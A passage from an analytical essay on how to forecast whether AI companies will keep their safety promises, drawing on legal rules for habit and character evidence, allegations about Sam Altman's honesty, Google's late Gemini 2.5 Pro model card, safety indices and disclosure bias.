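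This rule does track the strength of the evidence. The notes name two key factors, "adequacy of sampling and uniformity of response", which are roughly the number of opportunities and the proportion that went the same way. They set no threshold for either. In one case they cite, a court admitted evidence that a man who died in a plane crash had flown four other aircraft from the same factory to his employer, which helped to show that he was the pilot and not a passenger. In another, a court refused evidence that a defendant was religious and so would have been at home on the Sabbath, because religious observance depends too much on choice to be invariable.

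AI labs have routine practices in this sense. Publishing a safety document with each new model could become one within a few years, since the occasion recurs and the response is the same each time. The promises that matter most are the least likely to become habits. Holding back a valuable model because it failed a test could not become one, because the occasion is rare and the lab has to make a deliberate decision each time.

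#### Coincidence and similarity

In *Rex v. Smith* (1915), an English court tried George Joseph Smith for murdering a wife who had drowned in her bath. Smith's defence was that she had fainted. The court allowed the prosecution to prove that two other women he had married had also drowned in their baths, and the jury convicted him. The reasoning, which lawyers call the doctrine of chances, depends on how often accidents like that happen to one husband and doesn't require a view about Smith's character.

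The same argument works for companies. Any lab may forget a deadline, but if a lab only ever forgets deadlines that would have delayed a launch, it is hard to believe the lapses are accidental. However, the doctrine depends on the incidents being independent and on knowing how often they happen by accident. Five late reports in a year would be remarkable at a company that publishes six, but not at one that publishes 200.

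Canada's Supreme Court set out a fuller test in *R. v. Handy* (2002), where the prosecution wanted to support a charge of sexual assault with evidence that the accused had assaulted his former wife seven times. According to a later judgment, Yukon Courts' *R. v. J.B* (2011), the factors the Supreme Court told judges to weigh include how close in time the acts were, how similar in detail, how many there were, whether they shared distinctive features, and whether anything had intervened. Such evidence gets its force from the connection between the earlier acts and the precise issue in dispute, according to judges-juges.ca's *Keeping Up Is Hard to Do*, a Canadian judge's reading blog.

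Nearly all of those factors concern the strength of the evidence, and they carry over well. Intervening events matter to a forecaster because they may have removed the cause. Collusion also matters, and it was important in *Handy*. The accused's former wife and the complainant had talked about his past before the alleged assault, and the prosecution could not rule out that one account had shaped the other. The court excluded the evidence partly out of fairness to the accused, but two accounts that share a source are also weaker evidence than two independent ones.

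#### A company's standard procedure

Employment law has the closest legal match to a claim about a company's pattern. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its best driving jobs. The Supreme Court said the government had to prove that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure", and that isolated or sporadic acts were not enough.

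The discrimination claim succeeded with two kinds of evidence. Of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames, although these groups made up about 9% of its workforce. Witnesses also described more than 40 instances of discrimination. Their testimony pointed to a cause, which the totals could not do alone, but without the totals it had no denominator.

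The following month the Supreme Court decided another case, about the Hazelwood school district near St Louis, that depended on which pool of teachers the district's hiring was compared with. Over two years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. If the pool of qualified teachers included the city, 15.4% of it was Black, and hiring in proportion would have meant about 62 Black teachers. Without the city, the pool was 5.7% Black and the expected number fell to about 23, a shortfall of eight that could plausibly be chance. The court sent the case back for a decision about which pool was right.

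*Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows how strict a court can be about which violations count as similar. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row, after New Orleans prosecutors hid a blood test that would have helped him. He sued the district attorney's office for failing to train its staff. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the decision, a pattern of similar violations is "ordinarily necessary" in such a claim. Louisiana courts had overturned four other convictions because the office withheld evidence, but none of them involved physical or scientific evidence. The justices ruled five to four that those cases were too dissimilar and took away Thompson's $14 million award.

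A forecaster should not copy that reasoning, because the court was deciding whether the office's head had enough warning to be at fault for not acting. Four earlier cases of hidden evidence would have been very informative for predicting whether the office would hide evidence again, whatever kind of evidence it was.

### The claims about Sam Altman's honesty

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it gave the public one reason, his lack of candour, and no examples. People have since learned much more, partly because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competing lab, took the company to court. (A jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.)

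Altman's accusers described a pattern of behaviour. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed this on the witness stand. Helen Toner, another of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that there was "no one single cause". The board was concerned about his honesty and candour, and about his resistance to its oversight. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) adds that Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year.

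Toner had given examples in a 2024 interview. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had more than once given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In response, OpenAI's new board chair cited the independent review of the dismissal, which had found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

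The most specific allegation came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

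In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* also reports that colleagues based their case against Altman on a pattern rather than a single dispute.

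Altman denies being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, he replied that he had heard people say that.

#### Are the acts similar?

The full list of complaints against Altman mixes different kinds of conduct. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers combined the former colleagues' testimony with older criticism from Altman's career and with OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake, such as the fusion firm Helion. Those dealings may be a conflict of interest, but a conflict of interest isn't a false statement, so they should be counted separately.

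Several similar allegations remain. In each, Altman allegedly gave untrue or incomplete information to people who were supposed to supervise him or check a decision, and the information was about what they were checking. Murati's account fits this description, as do Toner's claims about the safety processes and the investment fund. This list is much shorter than the one the lawyers presented, but it supports a more specific prediction.

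#### Are they separate?

The allegations are not fully independent of one another. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo, and perhaps all of them, had come from Murati. The board had relied on that memo. Treating Murati's testimony, Sutskever's memo and the board's decision as three separate findings of dishonesty therefore counts some of the same material three times.

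Complaints are stronger evidence of a pattern when they are independent. Suppose 60% of a deceptive chief executive's close colleagues would complain about his honesty, compared with 20% of the close colleagues of an honest but abrasive one. Each independent complaint then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of deception, so four have a combined ratio of 81. If one of the four only repeats another, the combined ratio is 27.

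Amodei's memos are probably more independent, because he left OpenAI at the end of 2020, well before the events that Murati described. He now runs OpenAI's closest rival and Murati has also founded an AI company, so both would gain if customers trusted Altman less. That is a reason to be cautious about what they say today. It is a weaker objection to what Sutskever wrote while he still worked at OpenAI, and it doesn't apply to a document that Altman wrote himself.

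#### Out of how many?

Nobody can say how many statements Altman made to colleagues in those years, or how many were accurate. A chief executive makes thousands. He would have told someone that a model had passed a safety step, or didn't need to, far less often. OpenAI could probably count those statements from its own files, but it hasn't published a count.

Colleagues who did not complain belong in the calculation too, though reporters and opposing lawyers seldom seek them out. Suppose the four accusers were among ten people who worked closely with Altman, and the other six, when asked, had no complaint. On the invented figures, each colleague with no complaint has a likelihood ratio of one half (40% against 80%), so the six together reduce the combined ratio from 81 to about 1.3.

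The staff letter of November 2023 is almost no evidence about what most employees thought of Altman's honesty, because two of his main accusers also backed his return. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Murati had doubts about how he led, but pushed for his return because she thought the company would otherwise fall apart. Sutskever signed the letter, and testified that he did so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

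It also matters how common such complaints are. The *New Yorker* reported that partners at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had lost trust in him and that he had been pushed out. Its founder, Paul Graham, denies removing him. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*, a commentary on the investigation, quotes Graham explaining a remark that Altman may have been lying about whether the partners were happy. Graham said that every president of the firm tends to tell him the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor was wrong about it too. If so, the incident has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is about as likely with an honest president as with a dishonest one. The commentary also fairly points out that Graham has defended Altman's departure without ever vouching for his honesty, but people have many reasons for not volunteering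 a character reference.

#### Is the cause still at work?

If the cause is how Altman deals with people who can say no to him, that cause remains, because he still runs OpenAI. But the best-documented examples date from 2023 or earlier, and the more recent complaints are about business agreements instead. *Daring Fireball* quotes an unnamed Microsoft executive who told the *New Yorker* that Altman had "reneged on agreements". A deal that OpenAI signed with Amazon in 2026 has also caused friction with Microsoft, though OpenAI maintains that the deal does not breach any agreement.

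The evidence is stronger than a single episode would provide. People in different jobs described similar conduct, one of them gave a checkable example under oath, and some wrote their complaints down before they had a lawsuit or a competing business to promote. A director or regulator could reasonably ask for the paperwork whenever Altman says that a safety step is complete. But this evidence can't establish what percentage of OpenAI's promises will fail, because the accusers shared material and nobody has counted the honest statements.

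### From a person to a company

A conclusion about Altman is only partly a conclusion about OpenAI, though many people treat the two as the same. He or someone acting for him usually decides when to release a model, but many people are involved in carrying out a company's promises. Murati, for example, doubted what Altman told her, asked the general counsel and discovered the discrepancy.

How much one person's honesty affects a company's behaviour depends on how many decisions that person controls. Suppose the chief executive effectively controls half of the decisions that could break a promise. If he is deceptive, the company breaks 50% of the promises he controls and 10% of the rest. If he is honest, it breaks 10% of all its promises. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that he is deceptive should expect the company to break 20% of its promises. If new testimony raises that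 belief by 40 points, to 90%, the forecast rises by only eight points, to 28%.

If Altman controls every decision, the same testimony raises the forecast from 30% to 46%. So anyone using his character to predict OpenAI's conduct should spend less effort on further anecdotes about him and more on finding out who else has to agree before OpenAI can release a model.

Inferring dishonesty from a bad pattern can also be a mistake. A company whose staff are all honest can still fail repeatedly at a task if everyone is busy and no one is responsible for it.

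### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It published no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In July 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House to publish this information for every significant new model. Google had made further promises about openness at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

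A six-page card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Critics called it thin, and Google issued a fuller version on 28 April. Google said that the March release was "experimental" and that it had tested the model beforehand. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

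The missing card, the thin card, the delay before the fuller one and the parliamentarians' protest make a single episode, though a hostile critic could list them separately. All four concern one release, and the protest is a reaction to the other three.

Finding a pattern requires looking at other releases. A simple way to choose them without regard to the outcomes is to take the first model of each Gemini generation up to the end of 2025, which gives five. Google published technical reports at the launch of Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and of Gemini 1.5 Pro two months later. It released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 but didn't publish the model card until April 2025. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was also late. Gemini 3 Pro had a card on the day of its release in November 2025.

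Two late documents out of five are about four times as likely from a company that breaks half its promises as from one that breaks 10%. But both late documents appeared in the same month, which suggests that they were stuck in the same queue or subject to the same policy. If Google made one decision that delayed both, they count as one breach in four opportunities, which is slightly more likely from the 10% company, by about 1.2 to 1.

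Google's explanation, that it exempts experimental models, might account for the delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It doesn't fully account for the delay with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had made generally available in February 2025, about two months before its model card appeared. So the exemption can't have been the only cause. Haste is a more likely cause, because it would explain both delays.

The release of Gemini 3 Pro is the best evidence about whether the cause of the delays persists. Google called the model a "preview", a label that could have supported the same excuse, but it published the model card the same day. In the meantime, Google had faced public criticism and signed a European code of practice that calls for this kind of documentation. One card published on time doesn't establish a new routine, but it makes further delays look less likely than they did in April 2025.

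Publishing a report late is also different from releasing a model without testing it, and Google says it did the tests. But for the 22 days before the card appeared, people outside the company could not tell whether it had.

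## What the documents leave out

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days late, but much of what an AI company does stays hidden for longer, or permanently. A breach enters the governance record only if someone documents it, so the record can omit breaches that happened. It can also include some that didn't, if a report is wrong.

How much it misses depends on how likely a breach is to come to light. Call that probability d. If nobody invents breaches, hearing nothing about a breach has a likelihood ratio of

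1 / (1 − d)

in favour of there having been none. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a lab ran a promised safety test and that it skipped the test, and then hears nothing. If the public would learn of a skipped test 90% of the time, the ratio is 10, and the forecaster can be 91% confident that the lab ran the test. If the public would learn of it only 20% of the time, the ratio is 1.25 and the forecaster's confidence should rise from 50% to just 56%.

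### How conduct becomes public

Companies write most of the record themselves, including the model cards, safety frameworks and risk reports, and they decide what to leave out. A company has more reason to admit a small lapse, like Anthropic's three-day delay, than one that could lead to a lawsuit.

Leaks come from insiders who know about a problem, want others to know and are able to bear the consequences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Its reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company. Silence from former Meta employees is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is wrong there. Leaks also overrepresent conflict, because people rarely leak evidence that things went well, such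 as a memo showing that safety tests finished on time.

A lawsuit can force out documents that a company would not publish and its employees would not leak. Elon Musk's lawyers obtained a journal that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman kept in the company's early days. They questioned him about an entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, as reported in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Mira Murati also gave her account of the skipped safety review under oath in that case. But courts open the files of whoever is sued, and the lawyers choose the extracts. Neither Anthropic nor Google was a defendant, so someone who compares the three companies' records will find more embarrassing court material about OpenAI, whether or not OpenAI behaved worse.

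Regulators can demand information that a company would rather keep private, but they need a legal reason to ask. California's attorney general could negotiate over OpenAI's safety committee because OpenAI was restructuring a charity, but the state had no such grounds with Google. More official evidence may be coming. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear whether the public will see what the auditors find.

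Campaigners mostly collect information that others have already found. In 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, an online compilation of concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. It can save a researcher weeks of searching. But critics compiled it, and it doesn't count the promises OpenAI has kept. Because it covers only one company, it also can't show whether OpenAI's rivals do any better.

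### What a score of zero means

One way to reduce this kind of selection is to ask the same questions about every company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for the eight commitments that Google and 15 other companies signed between July 2023 and July 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company brings in outsiders to attack its models before release, which gave 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

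OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The average score for that was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

That 17% is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives that figure but its results section gives 23%. The whole difference comes from three yes-or-no answers about Palantir. Palantir gets full marks for protecting weights in the detailed scores, but the introduction lists it among the companies with none.

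A company scored zero when the researchers found no public evidence that it had done what it promised, but it may still have kept the promise. Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and that disclosing too much about how a company guards its weights could make them easier to steal.

How much a zero should count against a company depends on whether the company would have published the evidence if it had any. OpenAI scored zero for having a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or sabotage its models. If only 20% of companies with such a programme would describe it in public, finding no description is very weak evidence that there is no programme, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. OpenAI also scored zero for reporting its main model's limitations and appropriate uses. Those zeros are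 more serious because OpenAI had promised to publish this information, so leaving it out broke the promise, provided the researchers searched properly and judged the documents fairly.

A point does not prove that a company kept its word either. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of them made no models that produce sound or images. All 16 earned a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta's work with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

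Small differences between companies' totals mean little. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators and Google 23, but the two scorers at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company. Apple's total of four is too low for such disagreement to explain, though it may partly reflect how little Apple publishes.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in the first round also scored higher than those that signed in the second, and the researchers suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments. That may be right, but these companies also publish a great deal about their models for other reasons, which could also explain their higher scores. Because the method counts published evidence, it can't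 distinguish between the two explanations.

### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies more on expert judgement. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public material and a survey of the companies. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average across the areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

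| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places, although Alibaba Cloud missed fifth by a hundredth of a point. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answers also give reviewers something to credit, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how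 far the reviewers disagreed.

The reviewers' most useful finding for a forecaster is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pause commitments, which are promises to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are not adequate. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated from its commitments. These findings don't depend on the grades, and anyone can check them by comparing the old texts with the new ones, so it matters less who the reviewers were.

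It matters more for the grades. In a summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute says one of its aims is "creating reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. It chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for the ethical regulation of AI.

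If the reviewers are all stricter than most experts would be, every grade will be too low, but the order of the companies could still be right. Some indicators could affect the order as well as the grades. One is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can disagree with that call and still keep every promise it makes.

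Mistral, the French company in last place, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with the safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is also a risk. Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One rewards safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or further training by a customer, which a developer can do much less to ensure after customers have downloaded the model.

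But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. A company can write one no matter how it releases its models, and Mistral committed to developing one at the Seoul summit in 2024. Mistral and DeepSeek also did much worse than the others on standard safety tests, which don't depend on what a company discloses. In December 2026, an independent tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents added evidence of this kind. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on it. Mistral could reply that its customers add controls that the testers did not.

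The index and the White House study both rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta. Both rely heavily on what companies publish, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. A company that was merely more open than its rivals would do well on both.

### Why open companies can look worse

Openness can also count against a company, because it gives critics more failures to find. In a classic 1996 study of hospitals, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, reported that better-led teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors. She had expected them to make fewer mistakes.

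Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises Edmondson's paper on drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential reports from staff. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff and found that units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more recorded errors (a correlation of 0.74).

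Her explanation was that staff in those units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. A nurse in one of the punitive units who had made a mistake felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad," according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

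The apparent link between good coaching and errors was much weaker when investigators did not have to rely on what staff chose to tell them, which also supports her explanation. Good coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only because staff had volunteered them. For errors that also turned up in patients' charts, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance with only eight units.

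Edmondson could not separate the errors staff made from the errors someone detected, so she could not tell whether the open units were safer. A company that publishes many lapses therefore can't cite her study as proof that it commits few.

In the 2026 index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external safety tests related to internal use of its models, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Future of Life Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use, but made no such recommendation to the companies that had disclosed nothing on the subject. The advice is sensible, and the reviewers still ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. But judging the companies by the number of specific criticisms they received would penalise OpenAI for disclosing more.

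Suppose an open lab and a secretive lab each make 100 promises. The open lab breaks 10 and the public learns of 80% of its breaches, so its record shows 8. The secretive lab breaks 20 and the public learns of 10%, so its record shows 2. Outsiders could recover the true figures by dividing each count by the lab's disclosure rate, but they rarely know that rate.

An auditor could estimate what share of its lapses a lab discloses. If the auditor searches the lab's files and finds ten lapses, eight of which the lab had already published, the share is probably about 80%. This works only if the auditor searches independently, rather than looking where the lab has already looked. The auditors that American labs must now hire could make this comparison if they get access to the files and permission to publish the result.

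The public's reaction affects the disclosure rate too. A later study of hospital surveys, summarised on the US government's patient-safety website, AHRQ PSNet, linked frequent error reporting most strongly to feedback about errors and to signs that the hospital was learning from them. If critics treat a lapse that a lab published as harshly as one it hid, labs will have little reason to publish the next one.

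### What the Musk verdict settled

An official decision is evidence only about the question the court or agency decided, even if it can seem more reliable than anything companies or critics publish. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business for their own benefit. After a three-week trial, the jury decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late, which did not settle whether the accusation was true.

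Musk had three years to bring his main claim, breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that the time had run out, because he stopped donating directly in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. According to the Daily Journal, timing was the first question on the verdict form, and the jurors did not go on to the others. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

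Both sides then claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts", though they had made no finding about most of them. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", which is closer to the truth. But Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* also quotes him as saying there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and the jury made no finding on that either. Musk said he would appeal.

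The verdict is about as likely whether or not OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, so it provides little evidence on that question. It does count slightly against Musk's account of what he learned and when. The verdict doesn't change the strength of the testimony and documents from the trial, so a forecaster can still use Murati's evidence or Brockman's journal.

A company that settles a case may have done wrong, or it may have wanted to avoid the cost of a trial. The index's reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, which is evidence about Meta's conduct. They also faulted OpenAI and Google over a number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to users' deaths. Those are accusations, and a forecaster should keep them separate from findings until a court has ruled on what happened.

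### How to grade a source

A forecaster should start by asking who made the source and how close they were to the events. Brockman wrote his journal at the time and helped make the decisions, so it is good evidence of what he was thinking. A single entry chosen by an opposing lawyer is weaker evidence, because the surrounding pages might change its meaning. With a compilation like The OpenAI Files, the forecaster should trace each item back to the court filing, company document or interview it came from and grade that instead. The items will vary in strength, and several may come from the same person.

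What the source's maker stood to gain also matters. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that its outside tests finished late, so the admission is probably true. Companies' claims to have kept their promises deserve more suspicion. Meta said it had met the White House commitment on sharing information by publishing its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for paying people who report security flaws, without saying that the scheme covered its AI systems. A motive doesn't make a claim false, though, and it hardly matters when readers can check the claim. Campaigners wanted to embarrass the labs over their pause commitments, but anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

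Finally, a forecaster who finds no record of an event should ask whether the event would have left one. If OpenAI's safety committee ordered the company to hold back a model and the company obeyed, outsiders might notice only that the model came out late. If the company defied the order, an angry employee might well tell a reporter. A forecaster who counted only the known orders would therefore underestimate how often OpenAI complies. The committee could fix this by publishing each year how many releases it had reviewed, how many it had ordered the company to delay, and how many of those orders the company had followed.

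## What persists when a company changes its people, structure or incentives

Even a complete record describes a company as it used to be. Since November 2023, OpenAI has replaced most of its board, changed its legal form and removed the limit on what its investors can earn, and Anthropic has listed its shares. Using older events to predict either company's conduct assumes that whatever caused those events is still there.

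### The argument from character

The usual form of this reasoning is an argument from character, which has four premises:

1. The company acted in a certain way.
2. It did so because of a disposition.
3. It still has that disposition.
4. The coming situation is of a kind that would bring the disposition out.

Suppose a forecaster gives each premise an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four hold is only 41%. If a company with a live disposition to break its word would break the next promise 90% of the time, and an ordinary company would do so 30% of the time, the forecast of a breach should be 55%. A critic who takes the argument for granted will say 90%. (All these figures are invented.)

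People can agree on what happened at a company and still disagree about which events were the company's act. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and staff and investors then forced his return. Defenders can cite the dismissal as proof that OpenAI's safeguards worked, while critics can point to the reversal as proof that they didn't. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, consider the whole sequence and conclude that commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism meant to protect the mission. Their description is fairer because the dismissal lasted only a few days.

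One objection to the claim that a disposition caused the act is that almost any company would have done the same. Few young technology firms could survive losing nearly all their staff, so most boards would probably have given in too. If so, the episode is evidence about boards in general and only incidentally about OpenAI.

Changes in staff, rules or incentives may since have removed the disposition behind a lab's past conduct. Even if it has survived, it may be too narrow to matter. For example, a company that reliably keeps its agreements with regulators may be careless about promises nobody can enforce.

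### Whether a company can have a disposition at all

A more basic objection is that only people have characters, so talk of a company's character is a loose way of describing whoever works there.

Kim (2000), a law professor, disagrees in *Characteristics of Soulless Persons*, treating character as an "internal operating system", meaning the rules and procedures that organise behaviour. In a company these include the organisation chart and the policies that decisions have to follow. On this view, the entire staff could change without much change in the company's character. Kim borrows an extreme example from the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a widget maker buys back all its own shares, hands its operations to computers and lets its last employee go, yet carries on much as before.

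In *Group agency*, the philosophers List and Pettit also argue that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above their members. Their case draws on a puzzle about voting, which Pettit set out in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). Three judges must decide whether to order a retrial, and either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession would justify one. One judge thinks the evidence was inadmissible, another thinks the confession was forced, and the third accepts neither. If they vote on the outcome, they order a retrial by two to one. If they vote on each ground separately, they reject both by two to one, so there is no retrial.

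A lab's safety committee could face the same problem. One member might think a model too dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons, another only because it could help hackers, and a third might disagree with both. A majority would vote to hold the model back, but if the committee voted on each risk separately, neither would get a majority and the model would be released. So a forecaster who knew every member's opinion would still need to know the committee's voting procedure.

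In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) object that the formal conditions behind List and Pettit's argument do not naturally describe how groups reach judgements. The objection is a serious problem for the claim that group agents are common, but it matters less for predicting what a company will do, because a company can have stable tendencies whether or not it is an agent in the philosophers' sense.

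Kim's main conclusion is that Rule 404's ban on character evidence should not protect corporations. Kim argues that the best reason for the ban is respect for human autonomy, which companies lack. When Kim was writing, American courts mostly assumed, without much discussion, that the ban did cover companies. If Kim is right, there is one less objection to using a company's past against it, but the evidence is no stronger.

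Kim's argument that corporate character lasts is also weaker than it looks. It relies partly on the philosopher Peter French, who holds that a company's central policies are fixed and that a radical change of policy creates a different corporation. On this view, character persists by definition. French's view might imply that Anthropic became a new company in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework and dropped its promise to pause, but that wouldn't help anyone decide how much of its earlier record still applies.

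### What psychologists found when they studied people

Psychologists have long disputed how well a person's past acts predict the next one. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp, using daily records of how outgoing each boy was in 21 situations, such as how much he talked at meals. If being outgoing were a general trait, a boy who talked a lot at meals should also have spent little time playing alone, but the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls that the result shocked Newcomb and led him to change fields. Mischel's 1968 review of decades of similar findings started a dispute over whether personality traits predict much at all.

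Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are noisy and that researchers should average over many of them. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* explains that a person is sometimes a little bolder than usual and sometimes a little shyer, and that these variations tend to cancel out over many occasions.

Both men had a point, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the correlation between any two acts is r, and an observer has averaged k of them. Then

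correlation with the average of k new acts = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

correlation with one new act = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With Newcomb's figure of 0.14 for r, this gives:

| Acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
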